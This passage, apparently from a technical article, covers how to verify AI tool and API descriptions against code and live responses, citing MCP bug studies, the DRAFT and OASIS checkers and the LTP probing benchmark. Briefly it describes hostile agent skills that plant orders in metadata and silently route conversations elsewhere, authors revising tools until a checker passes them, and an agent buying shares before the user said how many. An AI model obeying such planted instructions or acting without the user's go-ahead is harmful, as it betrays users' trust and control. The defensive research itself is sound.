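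The weather tool is probably the least dangerous, because an agent that asks it for a forecast gets an exchange rate, and most agents would notice. The agent may realise that the description is wrong even before calling the tool if it sees that the function is named `query_exchange_rates` and takes two currency codes.

The other cases are harder to notice because the tool does what the agent wanted. The PDF tool returns Markdown, and its response need not mention the upload. A rewriter that called this tool would get a successful conversion, and a test like Play2Prompt's would give the description a perfect score. The document tool returns the right text on every call while files accumulate on the disk.

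The trading tool's mismatch is the most serious. An agent that is unsure whether the user wants to go ahead might call the tool anyway, expecting the approval step mentioned in the description to catch a mistake. But the tool has no such step, and the order goes straight to the exchange.

It also shows that changing the description to match the code isn't always the right fix. If a rewriter deleted the sentence about approval, the description would be accurate, but the tool would still trade without the user's approval, which the developer may have meant to require. A checker can detect that the text and the code disagree, but someone who knows what the tool is for has to decide which one to change.

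### Wrong field names in bug reports

Sometimes the code is clearly at fault. *Real Faults in Model Context Protocol (MCP) Software* (Taraghi, Morovati and Khomh, March 2026) classified 407 bug reports from projects that provide MCP servers, assigning 419 labels because some reports described more than one fault. Eighteen labels concerned the handling of tool responses. Seven of those were mismatches in structure or format, including incorrect field names, which led to parsing failures or misread responses.

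Another seven were responses that were too large. One server for storing an agent's memories returned 1,536 numbers with every fact, which increased a response from about 5,000 tokens to more than 250,000. A description could list every field of that response correctly without indicating its size to an agent.

Five more reports, under a separate heading, described tools that logged an operation as successful although it hadn't had the intended effect. A description of a success flag, such as "The response contains `success: true` when the call works", may match the code exactly, but an agent can't rely on the flag if the code sets it without checking the result.

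Response faults made up only about 4% of the labels, but they were the most common fault in a survey of people who work with MCP. Two-thirds of those who answered the question had encountered one, though the exact share isn't reliable because the survey had only 41 valid responses. Bug reports may undercount these faults because people don't always notice them, for example when a program silently treats a missing field as empty. Taraghi and colleagues recommend checking the structure, size and error format of responses even after a call succeeds, and testing with empty, partial and malformed results.

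### Honest mistakes and deliberate deception

A mismatch is an honest error if the developer believed the description or didn't keep it up to date, and deliberate if the developer knows the text is misleading and wants agents or users to rely on it. The same description and code can fit either explanation. The missing approval step, for example, might be an unfinished feature or a false assurance meant to encourage people to install the tool. Shi and colleagues therefore avoid attributing intent to individual developers.

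In *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, Wu, Li and Liu (2026) compared the declared and actual capabilities of 49,943 agent skills from a public registry and found discrepancies in at least 80.0% of them. That is far more than the 35% of MCP servers with a mismatch, partly because they counted even ordinary undeclared capabilities, such as reading a file. They then used rules and a language model to classify the likely cause of 163,754 discrepancies, attributing 81.1% to oversight and 18.9% to hostile intent.

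These percentages rely on motives inferred from the skills' contents, since nobody asked the developers. They are also percentages of discrepancies, not of skills, and one hostile skill can contain many discrepancies. But they support the view that most mismatches are ordinary mistakes.

Skills that read one file and wrote another without declaring it were hostile in only 8% of cases, but undeclared code that collected data and sent it elsewhere was hostile much more often. Text that gives the agent orders instead of describing the tool is also a warning sign. One skill was described as a link to a messaging service, but its metadata included an order to use it for every question, and other instructions silently sent each conversation through a background script.

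A rewriter could make a skill like this look more trustworthy. If it replaced the orders with a neutral summary of the messaging feature, later agents would no longer receive the orders, but reviewers of the new text would lose the clearest sign that something was wrong.

The difference also affects how far to trust an automatic check. Developers who make honest mistakes aren't trying to avoid detection, so a checker's results on one sample of their tools should roughly predict its results on the next. A deceptive author can keep revising a tool until the checker passes it, and we can infer little from the 83% recall about how often that would work. For tools from unknown authors, Shi and colleagues recommend limits that don't depend on the description, such as running the tool in isolation, restricting where it can send data, and having the agent's application, not the tool, ask the user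 to confirm important actions.

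## Checking each claim against live responses

Many public tools get their responses from a remote API, so reading their code isn't enough to check their descriptions. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (2026) cites an analysis of 116 official MCP servers, 89% of which relied fully or partly on an existing REST API. Somebody has to call such a tool and compare the response with each claim in its description.

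### From a sentence to a test call

The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the description into claims.
2. Decide what response would refute each claim.
3. Make the calls that could produce such a response.
4. Mark each claim as supported, contradicted or untested.

Splitting sentences into separate claims matters because one sentence can contain both true and false claims. For example, "An invalid ID returns an error, and every response has a `success` flag" contains two claims, and each needs its own verdict.

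The second step depends on the form of the claim:

| Form | Example | What one response can do |
|---|---|---|
| Every call | "The response contains `basket_id`" | Refute it, but not prove it |
| Some calls | "The `overview` field may be empty" | Prove it, but not refute it |
| Exclusion | "`bike` accepts only the value 1" | Refute it, if another value works |
| Upper limit | "At most 50 results per request" | Refute it, if a request for 51 returns 51 |

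An API call supports a claim only if the response could have shown the claim to be false. A request for 10 results works whether the limit is 50 or 100, so it isn't evidence for either limit. To test an upper limit or an exclusion, the checker has to deliberately make a call that breaks the rule in the description, which Play2Prompt's examples rarely do.

A timeout or a rejected API key leaves a claim untested. If a response contradicts a claim, the rewriter should narrow or delete that claim and leave the others unchanged.

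### Three figures for one description

Let *S*, *C* and *U* be the numbers of supported, contradicted and untested claims. Let *B* be the number of behaviours on a list of what an agent needs to know, drawn up without looking at the description, and *b* the number of them that the description states correctly. Then

supported share = *S* / (*S* + *C*)

contradicted share = *C* / (*S* + *C* + *U*)

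coverage = *b* / *B*

Three invented rewrites of the same tool's description show how each figure can mislead on its own:

| Rewrite | Supported | Contradicted | Untested | Supported share | Contradicted share | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 0 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 2 of 10 |
| Full | 8 | 2 | 0 | 80% | 20% | 8 of 10 |
| Padded | 8 | 2 | 30 | 80% | 5% | 8 of 10 |

The short rewrite scores perfectly for truth, but an agent using it would still have to guess about most of the tool. The padded rewrite has the same two false claims as the full one, but its 30 untested claims lower its contradicted share to 5%. The supported share ignores untested claims, so it stays the same and doesn't show that three-quarters of the padded text is unchecked.

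The raw counts should appear beside the percentages because, if no claim is contradicted, the first two figures are 100% and 0% whether the checker tested one claim or fifty. All claims also count equally, so a false claim about an approval step before a trade counts the same as a misspelt field name.

### DRAFT's rewrite for TMDB's trending endpoint

TMDB's trending endpoint lists the films, shows and people attracting the most attention now. The original description explained the daily and weekly lists and gave the accepted values in two small tables. Qu and colleagues class this description as containing irrelevant information and present DRAFT's rewrite as an improvement.

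The original mentioned no filters, but the rewrite ends with the claim that the API "can filter content" by language preferences (`original_language`) and content restrictions (`adult`). Both are fields in TMDB's responses, so DRAFT apparently copied them from a response and presented them as filters a caller could set.

The reference page for TMDB's *All*, the mixed list, documents only two parameters, a time window in the path and a language code in the query that defaults to en-US. The language code sets the language of the returned text and doesn't select which titles appear.

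An input's absence from the reference doesn't prove it has no effect, because the same page omits `page`, which evidently works. Better evidence comes from TMDB's forum, where a user tried to sort the trending films by rating in June 2023. TMDB's administrator, Travis Bell, replied, "We don't support any filtering on the trending lists." He explained that the trending score changes every ten minutes and that TMDB's discover endpoint, which has filters, can't access it.

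The pagination claim has better support. *Movies*, a manual page for the client library @lorenzopant/tmdb, lists `page` as an optional input for trending films. In docs.rs' *tmdb_client 1.7.0*, a function for the older endpoint takes only the media type and time window, but it returns a paginated result. According to a reply in another forum thread, a trending request can go up to page 1,000, with at most 20 items per page. Bell also told Alex (2018), a forum user, that each page of a paginated response includes `page`, `total_results` and `total_pages`.

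But DRAFT's sentence also describes the totals as the pages and results "available", which would be false for the discover endpoint. A user in the thread about page limits found that a search had 965 pages, but a request for page 501 returned an error giving 500 as the maximum. TMDB keeps the full total so that callers can get an accurate count. The trending endpoint may work the same way once its total passes 1,000 pages.

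Its list of response fields for "trending items" is also faulty, because it names `gender`, `known_for_department` and `known_for`, which describe a person. DRAFT presumably based the list on a call that returned people and generalised from them to films and shows, much as it had generalised from crew credits to cast credits.

| Claim in DRAFT's rewrite | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| `media_type` is required and has four values | Supported | Original description, client library |
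| `time_window` is required and is day or week | Supported | TMDB's reference |
| Trending items have `gender` and `known_for` | Contradicted | These fields describe people, not films |
| Each `known_for` item has `title` and `release_date` | Untested | TMDB's television records use `name` and `first_air_date` |
| `page` moves through the results | Supported | Client library, forum |
| The response has `total_pages` and `total_results` | Supported | Bell's reply to Alex |
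| `total_pages` is the number of pages available | Untested | False of discover, unknown for trending |
| The API can filter by `original_language` | Contradicted | Bell's 2023 reply |
| The API can filter by `adult` | Contradicted | Bell's 2023 reply |

These verdicts are based on documentation and on statements from TMDB and its users, so a live call could still prove one wrong. For now, the supported share is 4/7 (57%) and the contradicted share is 3/9 (33%). Deleting the sentence about filters would raise the supported share to 80% and lower the contradicted share to 14%.

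Coverage depends on which behaviours are on the checklist. A reasonable checklist for this tool has ten: the media types, the time windows, the language setting, the page setting, the page size, the page cap, the totals, the fields for people, the fields for films and shows, and how quickly old activity stops counting. DRAFT's rewrite gets five of them right. The original documentation gave activity a half-life of 24 hours in the daily list and seven days in the weekly list, but DRAFT dropped both figures.

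The false filter could easily cause a silent failure. Suppose a user asks which Korean dramas are trending, and the agent sends `original_language=ko`. If TMDB ignores inputs it doesn't recognise, it returns the worldwide list, which the agent may then present as Korean. If the description had identified `original_language` as a response field, the agent could have fetched the list and kept only the items with the value `ko`.

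A call with `original_language=ko` would test the claim directly, because a single item in another language would refute it. The `adult` claim is better tested with `adult=true`, since any returned item marked `adult: false` would show that the filter doesn't work. A call with `adult=false` would prove little, because the list may contain no adult titles anyway.

Like DRAFT's rewrite, Glama's listing for *trending_all*, a public MCP tool that calls the same endpoint, offers such a filter. The tool accepts optional `include_adult` and `region` inputs and passes them to TMDB. The reference lists neither input, and if Bell's statement still holds, an agent that sets `include_adult` to false for a child's request gets no protection from it.

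### How much a few calls can prove

Suppose a claim covers every call, and a share *v* of calls would violate it. The chance that *n* independent calls all look clean is (1 − *v*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest violation rate that *n* clean calls leave open at 95% confidence:

*v* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a claim holds in all five test calls, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.45, so the claim can still be false for almost half of calls.

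| Clean calls | Violation rate still possible |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

Above about 20 calls, 3/*n* is a good approximation. One response usually tests several claims, since it either has or lacks each field the description names, so checking takes fewer calls per claim than the table may suggest.

The formula assumes that the test calls are a random sample of the calls agents will make, which they almost never are. Five lookups of well-known actors would all return credits without a `success` flag. These results would agree with DRAFT's claim that no response has the flag, but the claim is false for failed calls, which more lookups of the same kind wouldn't test.

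In another respect the formula is too pessimistic, because software mostly does the same thing under the same conditions. If the flag's presence depends only on whether the call failed, one successful call and one failed call are enough to check it. But it is hard to know which conditions matter, so when only a few calls are possible, varying them is more useful than repeating them. At a minimum, the calls should include successes, errors, empty results and each optional parameter.

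On the trending endpoint, eight calls would cover all four media types with both time windows. Four more could request page 2, a page beyond 1,000, an invalid time window and French text. Two more, with `original_language=ko` and `adult=true`, would bring the total to 14, nearly three times DRAFT's maximum. Those calls could settle every claim in the table except perhaps the one about available pages. A claim about empty results would remain untested because a trending list is unlikely to be empty.

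### Writing tests from the text

Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024), in *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, automated a similar check for comments on Java methods. They first had three models each write comments for 180 methods and compared the 540 comments with the code and the developers' own comments. About a fifth of GPT-4's comments contained a false statement, as did a third of GPT-3's and at least half of those from StarCoder, an open model.

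Kang and colleagues then tried nine existing ways to spot the inaccurate comments, including BLEU, which is half of DRAFT's stopping rule. None had a statistically significant relationship with accuracy. Asking GPT-3 whether the comment matched the code didn't work either.

Their own technique, document testing, hides a method's code from the model that writes the tests, so that the model tests what the comment says rather than what the code does. The model is given the comment, the method's name and arguments, and some help with setting up a test. It turns the comment's claims into properties of the form "WHEN [condition], THEN the method does [behavior]". It then writes three tests for each property, and a program runs them.

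According to one comment, a method for looking up a table value returns null if it doesn't recognise the column. When the test requested a column named "UnknownCol", the method raised an error instead. The test shows a developer which part of the comment is wrong.

A failed test isn't conclusive, because the model may have written a bad test. Kang and colleagues therefore combine the results using Bayes' rule. If *p*₁ is the chance that a test passes when the comment is accurate, and *p*₂ the chance when it isn't, the odds that the comment is accurate after *m* passes and *f* failures are

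odds = prior odds × (*p*₁/*p*₂)ᵐ × ((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₂))ᶠ

If *p*₁ is 0.9 and *p*₂ is 0.7, each pass multiplies the odds by about 1.3 and each failure divides them by 3, so one failure outweighs four passes. Failures also mattered more than passes in the experiments, where prediction was best when a failure counted more than ten times as much as a pass. This is because a comment with one false statement can pass every test of its true ones.

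Document testing did better than all nine alternatives but was far from reliable. It scored 0.67 at separating accurate comments from ones that misdescribed the code's behaviour, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. At one cut-off, it removed 46% of the inaccurate comments and kept 72% of the accurate ones. GPT-3.5 wrote the tests, so a current model would probably write better ones. Kang and colleagues gave each comment a single score, so judging each property separately should also help.

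For web APIs, Mazhar, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *OASIS*, come closest to the procedure set out here. They work with OpenAPI specifications, which describe a web API in a standard machine-readable format. They read a specification as seven kinds of claim:

| Kind | Example from a music server |
|---|---|
| Route | The address for updating a playlist folder exists |
| Parameter | The address includes the folder's ID |
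| Required | The request must contain `name` |
| Constraint | `name` has at most 191 characters |
| Status | The server answers with code 200 or 404 |
| Field | A successful response contains `user_id` |
| Authentication | The request needs an access token |

Their program, OASIS, drafts a specification from a service's source code and then has an agent test the draft against the running service. The agent first finds a request that the server accepts. It then changes one thing at a time, for example by leaving out a field the draft marks as required. If the server still accepts the request, the field isn't required.

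When OASIS revises the text, it adds a claim only if a response shows it and removes one only if a response contradicts it. Each edit can change only the part of the specification that the finding is about. OASIS changes nothing in response to internal server errors, whereas DRAFT turned a timeout into advice. OASIS also reads up to 20 responses for each success code and stops marking a field as required if any of those responses lacks it.

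DRAFT's mistake about the `success` flag would be less likely with a specification, which lists the response fields for each status code separately. But this only helps if the server uses different codes for success and failure. Walk Score returns code 200 for some failures, so a specification could list the fields of its successful and failed responses together.

To evaluate the result, Mazhar and colleagues wrote a separate program, the Scorer, that builds requests from a finished specification and uses the responses to judge whether the specification's claims are true. Across 30 services, 97% of the claims that a request could test were true. A person who reviewed the Scorer's verdicts agreed with 94% of them. In 107 of 117 cases where the Scorer's verdict conflicted with an existing reference specification, the verdict was correct, so a check against documentation alone would have counted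 many correct claims as errors.

The 97% figure doesn't cover claims that no request could test, and OASIS had the source code and a running copy of each service, which most rewriters of public tools don't have. An OpenAPI specification also lists its claims separately, while a model checking a prose description has to find them first and may miss or misread one. Still, the cost was only about one cent per route, so for many APIs expense is a poor reason to skip the check.

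*Leveraging Large Language Models to Improve REST API Testing* (2023) presents RESTGPT, an earlier program that extracts parameter limits, formats, example values and rules about how operations work from the prose notes in a specification, then adds them to the machine-readable part. Another earlier program, NLP2REST, extracts such rules too but also tests them with real requests, according to Mazhar and colleagues.

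A few live calls can catch some of the details that models commonly invent. In *OOPS* (2026), a model that wrote specifications from source code sometimes gave the status codes 201 and 204, which good practice recommends, although the server returned the framework's default of 200. It also described one response as an object with a `message` field that wasn't there. One successful call to each endpoint would have exposed both errors.

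*You Can REST Now* (2024) describes a program that requests an address that almost certainly doesn't exist, to get an example of an error response. This request is easy to make and useful, but one example doesn't cover every error. TMDB, for instance, returns different messages for a malformed ID, an unknown person and a page number that is too high.

### Schemas that check every response

A test suite checks a description only when somebody runs it, but a program can check every later response against a schema. Contract-testing tools such as Schemathesis, Dredd and Prism compare an API's responses with its published specification and report any mismatch. Mazhar and colleagues note that these tools leave the specification unchanged.

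Output schemas allow much the same check for MCP tools. The July 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol allows them to use any keyword from the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema, a standard language for describing data, so they can express conditions. If an MCP server passed on TMDB's television credits unchanged as structured results, this schema would state the rule that DRAFT got wrong twice:

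```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "oneOf": [
    {
      "required": ["cast", "crew"],
      "not": { "required": ["success"] }
    },
    {
      "properties": { "success": { "const": false } },
      "required": ["success", "status_code", "status_message"]
    }
  ]
}
```

A response must fit exactly one of the two patterns. The *Knight Rider* response fits the first, and the error for person 99999 fits the second. If DRAFT had put its round 4 claim in a schema by making `success` required, the response to the next successful call would have failed validation. The next error response would have failed against a schema based on its round 5 claim.

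However, a schema has to be strict to be useful. In JSON Schema, listing a field under `properties` doesn't require it to be present. If a rewriter invents a field and lists it there but not under `required`, a program can validate thousands of responses against the schema without detecting that the field doesn't exist.

A response can pass even a strict schema and still contradict the documentation. The second weather tool in the Model Context Protocol specification must return a number called `temperature`, described as "Temperature in celsius". If the server returned 72 for a mild day in Fahrenheit, the response would pass validation because 72 is a number. To catch the error, someone would have to compare the response with another source or set a plausible range.

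A model can write such range checks. *RESTOR* (2026) has a model generate assertions from an API's documentation and recorded traffic, for example that a counter is never negative. It rightly prompts the model to write assertions that hold in all scenarios, not only for the example response. But this instruction supplies no evidence about the other scenarios, so each assertion still has to be tested. Running the assertions on older recorded responses would be a first check that needs no new API calls.

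### Calls that are unsafe, refused or out of date

The claims that most need checking are often the riskiest to test. Looking up trending films does no harm, but deleting a file or buying shares to test a claim may. According to *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (2026), Stein analysed 177,436 published MCP tools and found that tools that change things outside the agent rose from 27% to 65% of tool usage between November 2024 and February 2026.

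OASIS reduces the risk by working on a disposable copy of the service. It may delete only what it created in the same session, and it may not change the login details. It tests operations that create records first and those that delete them last. Outsiders usually can't copy the service, so they need a test account or a sandbox from the provider. Without either, the claim is untested, and the description should omit it or mark it as unconfirmed.

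Model Context Protocol (MCP) tools can have annotations that describe their behaviour, but the protocol requires clients to treat these as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server. A checker therefore can't rely on a server's annotations alone to decide whether a tool is safe.

The checker may also mistake limits on its own access for the API's behaviour. A key without the right permissions can make a working endpoint appear broken. If OASIS has been logged out, it logs back in and repeats the request. It leaves code 429 (too many requests) out of the specification because the agent may have caused it. A description can still mention a quota, but a run of refused calls isn't enough to establish what the quota is.

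Verdicts also go out of date. *MCPEvol-Bench* (2026) collected 9,273 past versions of 515 MCP servers, an average of 18 each. Bell told Alex in 2018 that callers could go up to page 1,000 of any request, but the discover endpoint later stopped at 500. A "supported" verdict therefore needs a date, just as a locked claim does. If the checker saves its test calls, rerunning them after each release takes little work, and a changed result shows which claim to revise.

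### When the response isn't live

Testing against a benchmark avoids most of these obstacles, but the benchmark's responses may not come from the API. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) notes that most tool-use benchmarks simulate APIs because real ones are unstable. ToolBench, for example, called real APIs, but when Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) tested those APIs in *StableToolBench*, only 44.4% of the calls succeeded.

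StableToolBench first looks for a stored response to the same call and, if there is none, tries the real API. If that fails, GPT-4 Turbo simulates a response from the original documentation, with up to five stored calls as examples. StableToolBench saves each new response, real or simulated, for later use. *Notation Matters* (2026) still used this setup for its experiments.

This makes scores much more stable and is a sensible design for comparing agents, but it is circular for checking descriptions. The old Walk Score documentation wrongly gave movie, series and episode as the values of `format`. A simulator that works from that text may well accept `format=movie` and return a convincing result, and a checker would then mark the false claim as supported. A correct rewrite could fail the check because it contradicts the documentation the simulator uses.

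Guo, Cheng and colleagues asked a person to judge 50 simulated responses, and 90% followed the documentation reasonably well. That is a good result for a benchmark, but the more closely a simulator follows the documentation, the less likely its responses are to reveal errors there. Readers can't rely on recognizing simulated responses either, because three people who compared them with real ones from 70 APIs had trouble telling them apart.

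*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) instead trains a model on real calls and responses, so the model's output should depend less on the documentation. The output is still a prediction of what the API would return, so it can't refute a claim by itself, but a surprising prediction may be a good reason to make a real call.

Stored real responses are better evidence, provided each is labeled with its source and date. An old response with a `success` flag proves that the API once returned that flag, but not that it still does. If a cache mixes real and simulated responses without labels, a checker can't tell whether the API ever returned the flag.

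## Giving agents raw responses: Lightweight Tool Probing

A developer who has stored real responses can also show them to the agent directly, instead of having a model describe them. In November 2026 Mao and colleagues published a method that does this, called Lightweight Tool Probing (LTP). Because no model rewrites the responses, they can't contain a field that a model invented. But a stored response may be out of date, unrepresentative or hard to interpret.

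### Trial calls first, excerpts later

Mao and colleagues illustrate the problem with an imaginary file API. Its documentation lists `open(path)` and `read(handle)` but doesn't explain what a handle looks like. An agent calls `read` with the file's name, gets an error, and may repeat the mistake in every new task.

With LTP, a model tries the tools once before any task, in a sandbox (an isolated copy that the experimenters can reset). The model reads the documentation and sets itself goals, such as finding out what a tool needs before it will work. It then pursues these goals in a fixed number of episodes (80 for the BFCL benchmark). It never sees the benchmark's tasks or their solutions.

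Each stored record has the tool's name, the call, the raw response and a short description that the model wrote. A program uses the description only to find the record later, and the agent never receives it. An error in the description can therefore make the program retrieve a less relevant response, but it can't give the agent false information.

Before each of the agent's decisions, the program searches the records of the tools available at that point. It leaves out error responses, ranks the others by the words they share with the conversation, and keeps at most one per tool. The agent gets up to three excerpts, totaling at most 1,800 characters, and a warning that the values come from the sandbox. In the file example, it would see that `read` took the handle `open` had returned. It would then open its own file and use the new handle, because the old one works only in the sandbox.

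### Three coverage scores

An agent can fail a task after getting most of it right, so Mao and colleagues also measure how many of the task's requirements its calls met. For each requirement they ask whether a suitable call got a response that was neither empty nor an error (*r* = 1 if so), whether that call's arguments were also correct (*p* = 1), and whether each argument also had a proper source, either a fixed value or the output of an earlier call (*b* = 1). For the *N* requirements that the user has raised so far,

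*R* = Σ*r* / *N*, *P* = Σ*p* / *N*, *B* = Σ*b* / *N*

Each test includes the one before it, so *B* ≤ *P* ≤ *R*. Suppose that `read` also takes a number of lines, and the user wants the first 20 lines of a report:

| The agent's calls | Response obtained | Arguments correct | Reference carried over |
|---|---|---|---|
| `read("report.txt", 20)`, which returns an error | No | No | No |
| `open` returns `h7`, then `read("h7", 10)` | Yes | No | No |
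| `read("h7", 20)` with a guessed handle that happens to work | Yes | Yes | No |
| `open` returns `h7`, then `read("h7", 20)` | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A task with four requirements that went these four ways would have *R* = 0.75, *P* = 0.5 and *B* = 0.25.

In one BFCL task the agent had to set a travel budget in dollars. Without LTP it looked up the fare and the exchange rate, then entered the unconverted 15,400 pounds. With LTP it entered 22,000 dollars. *R* was 1 both times, while *P* and *B* rose from 0.5 to 1.

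The scores don't penalise calls the user didn't ask for. In another task, an agent using Play2Prompt's text bought ten shares before the user had said how many to buy. It later placed the right order and got full marks on all three scores, although it failed the task. Like DRAFT's correct-path rate, the scores don't depend on the agent's final answer.

### Results on BFCL

The main test used 800 BFCL tasks in which an agent has to make several calls over a conversation. The agent ran on the July 2026 version of DeepSeek-V4-Flash. It completed 334 tasks with plain tool calling and 398 with LTP. LTP used 9% more tokens, including those spent on the trial calls.

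Mao and colleagues also adapted several other methods to BFCL, including Gecko, which refines an agent's calls on a simulator before the agent makes them. In a separate experiment, they compared EasyTool and Play2Prompt on 400 new tasks with Qwen3-8B, an open model with eight billion parameters.

| Method | DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 800 tasks | Tokens, relative to plain | Qwen3-8B, 400 new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
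| Plain tool calling | 41.75% | 1.00 | 36.42% |
| Play2Prompt | 46.13% | 2.31 | 36.25% |
| EasyTool | 48.38% | 2.02 | 42.00% |
| Gecko | 48.38% | 5.21 | Not reported |
| LTP | 49.75% | 1.09 | 43.00% |

LTP completed 11 more of the 800 tasks than EasyTool, but the difference isn't statistically significant (*p* = 0.47). Two further pairs of runs gave a 95% interval for the difference from 3.08 points in EasyTool's favour to 3.86 points in LTP's. EasyTool, which mostly shortens documentation, may therefore complete just as many tasks. LTP more clearly saves tokens, using about 30% fewer than EasyTool in those runs, even with the trial calls included.

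Play2Prompt's average gain came mostly from one kind of task. On tasks where the user at first leaves out a necessary value, its completion rate was 14 points higher than that of plain tool calling. On the other three kinds, its results ranged from one point worse to 2.5 points better. Fang and colleagues explain that Play2Prompt improves each tool's documentation separately. This may help less when the difficulty is passing values between tools.

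When Mao and colleagues made new trial calls and ran the 800 tasks three more times, LTP again improved success, from 37.04% to 43.33% on average, a gain of 6.29 points (95% interval 4.17 to 8.42). Plain tool calling completed 290 to 301 tasks in these runs, compared with 334 in the first run. That difference is larger than any gap between the top three methods in the table, so results from different batches can't be compared.

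LTP also raised success on 400 new tasks, written to rule out that the models had seen the public ones in training. The gain was 6.17 points for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and, with fresh trial calls for each run, 6.50 for Qwen3-8B. Larger models gained less on BFCL. GLM-5.3 gained about four points over three pairs of runs, and Qwen3.5-397B gained 1.63 in a single pair.

### The same observations in different forms

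These results don't show whether it matters that the responses are raw, because EasyTool and Play2Prompt differ from LTP in many other ways. Mao and colleagues therefore kept the trial calls and the selection of records fixed and changed only the form in which the agent received the records. At every step, they cut all the forms to the length of the shortest and gave them the same plain layout.

The examples in this table are invented and use TMDB's *Knight Rider* response. The scores are the percentages of tasks completed, out of the 800 BFCL tasks for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the 400 new tasks for Qwen3-8B.

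| What the agent received | Example | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | | 37.04 | 36.42 |
| Raw record | The call for ID 12345 and `{"cast": [], "crew": [{"name": "Knight Rider", "job": "Director"` … | 40.00 | 43.00 |
| Call without its response | The call for ID 12345 | 36.42 | 38.92 |
| Other tools' records | A response from a film search | 38.25 | 39.50 |
| Documentation repeated | "Get the TV show credits for a person." | 38.69 | 40.00 |
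| Faithful summary | "For ID 12345, `cast` was empty and `crew` had one credit, with `name` and `job`." | 40.17 | Not reported |
| Usage instructions | "Check `crew` as well as `cast`, and read the role from `job`." | 40.56 | Not reported |
| Short notes made during the trial calls | "Returns a person's TV credits." | Not reported | 35.67 |

Agents scored higher when given raw records than when given the same calls without the responses, by 3.58 points on DeepSeek-V4-Flash (interval 1.38 to 6.00) and by 4.1 points on Qwen3-8B (interval 0.1 to 8.7).

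Part of the gain may come from where the text appears. Repeating documentation during the task seems to help even when the agent already had it, and on Qwen3-8B this repetition accounts for 3.6 of the 6.6 points that raw records added. Xu and colleagues found a much stronger effect of position when they tested tools that had changed without notice. Agents succeeded in 99% of tasks with the current documentation in the task message, but in only 54–55% with the same text in the system prompt or the tool description, so an accurate description can evidently go unused because of where it appears.

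The faithful summaries did about as well as the raw records, scoring 0.17 points higher (the interval for raw minus summaries was −2.04 to 1.71). The usage instructions were also close, scoring 0.25 points lower than the raw records in the two runs that included both (the interval for raw minus instructions was −2.38 to 2.81). Their average in the table is higher because it covers two runs instead of three.

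So putting a response into prose probably harms an agent's performance little, if at all, as long as the prose keeps what the response contained. If rewriting were harmful in itself, these summaries should have done worse. A loss of more than two points is unlikely on this evidence.

The harm in the earlier cases came from adding claims that the API's responses didn't support. A faithful summary of the *Knight Rider* response would describe one call for one person, but DRAFT generalized it to "each credit", and Trace-Free+ added limits without any response to support them. The experiment tests a change of wording, so it doesn't show that methods that add claims are safe. Equal scores also don't prove that every summary was true.

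With the short notes, Qwen3-8B completed 35.67% of tasks, slightly fewer than with no extra text and 7.3 points fewer than with raw records (interval 2.3 to 14.2). Brevity alone can't explain the gap with raw records, which were no longer than the notes. Mao and colleagues argue that a summary can easily drop the details that determine whether an argument is correct, such as field names, value formats and the form of an identifier. A note like "Returns a person's TV credits" may be true, but it adds nothing to the documentation.

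However, no model in the table received both the notes and the faithful summaries. Qwen3-8B is much weaker than the other model and wrote its own notes, so they may have contained mistakes as well as omissions. Giving Qwen3-8B faithful summaries would help separate the two explanations.

Research on agents' memories also suggests that rewriting once does much less damage than rewriting repeatedly. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 turn correct solutions to visual puzzles into written lessons. The model had solved 19 of the puzzles without any lessons. It still solved all 19 when it wrote the lessons from all the solutions at once, but when it revised them after every puzzle, its accuracy fell to 52.6% by the tenth round.

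In a longer test, Zhang and colleagues looked for the part of the revision that did the damage:

| What the model could do with its lessons | Accuracy on new puzzles |
|---|---|
| Rewrite old lessons | 43.2% |
| Add new lessons with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add new lessons without seeing the old ones | 70.0% |
| Keep the raw solutions and write no lessons | 76.6% |

DRAFT's procedure is closest to the first row, but its losses should be smaller because it runs for at most five rounds. The gap between the last two rows suggests that even a first summary loses some information, a loss the comparison on BFCL didn't detect. Puzzle solutions may be harder to summarise than API responses.

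Hao, Jin and colleagues (2026) got a similar result on BFCL in *Pushing the Limits of LLM Tool Calling via Experiential Knowledge Integration*. They gave two Qwen3 models either correct sequences of calls from similar tasks or summaries of those sequences. The sequences and summaries worked about equally well, and both worked better than general advice for a whole category of requests. The sequences were known solutions, so they gave the agent more help than records of trial calls would.

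A developer can also keep both forms. *Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) presents WikiTrace, a system that links each written lesson from past tasks to the evidence behind it, so that the agent can check whether the lesson applies to its current task. Applied to API documentation, the same link would let an agent see that DRAFT's sentence about "each credit" came from one director's record.

### Why the 43.33% is a separate comparison

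LTP normally uses its own layout and up to 1,800 characters. In this form it scored 43.33%, compared with 40.00% for the shortened raw records in the same three runs. Mao and colleagues also compared this form with summaries under the same 1,800-character limit, and it scored 4.54 points higher (interval 2.42 to 6.62).

Layout alone could account for the 4.54-point lead of raw responses over summaries, because the two were laid out differently and the lead disappeared (−0.17) when they had the same length and layout. Testing the summaries in LTP's normal layout would settle the question. Until then, the 4.54-point lead is a reason to use LTP as its developers built it, but −0.17 is the better estimate of the effect of rewriting.

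The reasons to prefer raw records over faithful summaries are therefore mainly practical. Summarizing requires a model to make a second pass over all the records, which uses more tokens, and the model could add something false.

### How much evidence an agent needs

Eleven variations of LTP, each run twice on the 800 tasks, show which parts of it matter. In these runs, plain tool calling completed 36.94% of the tasks and full LTP completed 44.31%.

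| Variation | Success | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| Random tools, with no goals for the trial calls | 43.06% | 83% |
| Records for only half of the tools | 41.56% | 63% |
| One stored record per tool | 41.38% | 60% |
| Half the trial episodes, spread over all eight groups of tools | 41.00% | 55% |
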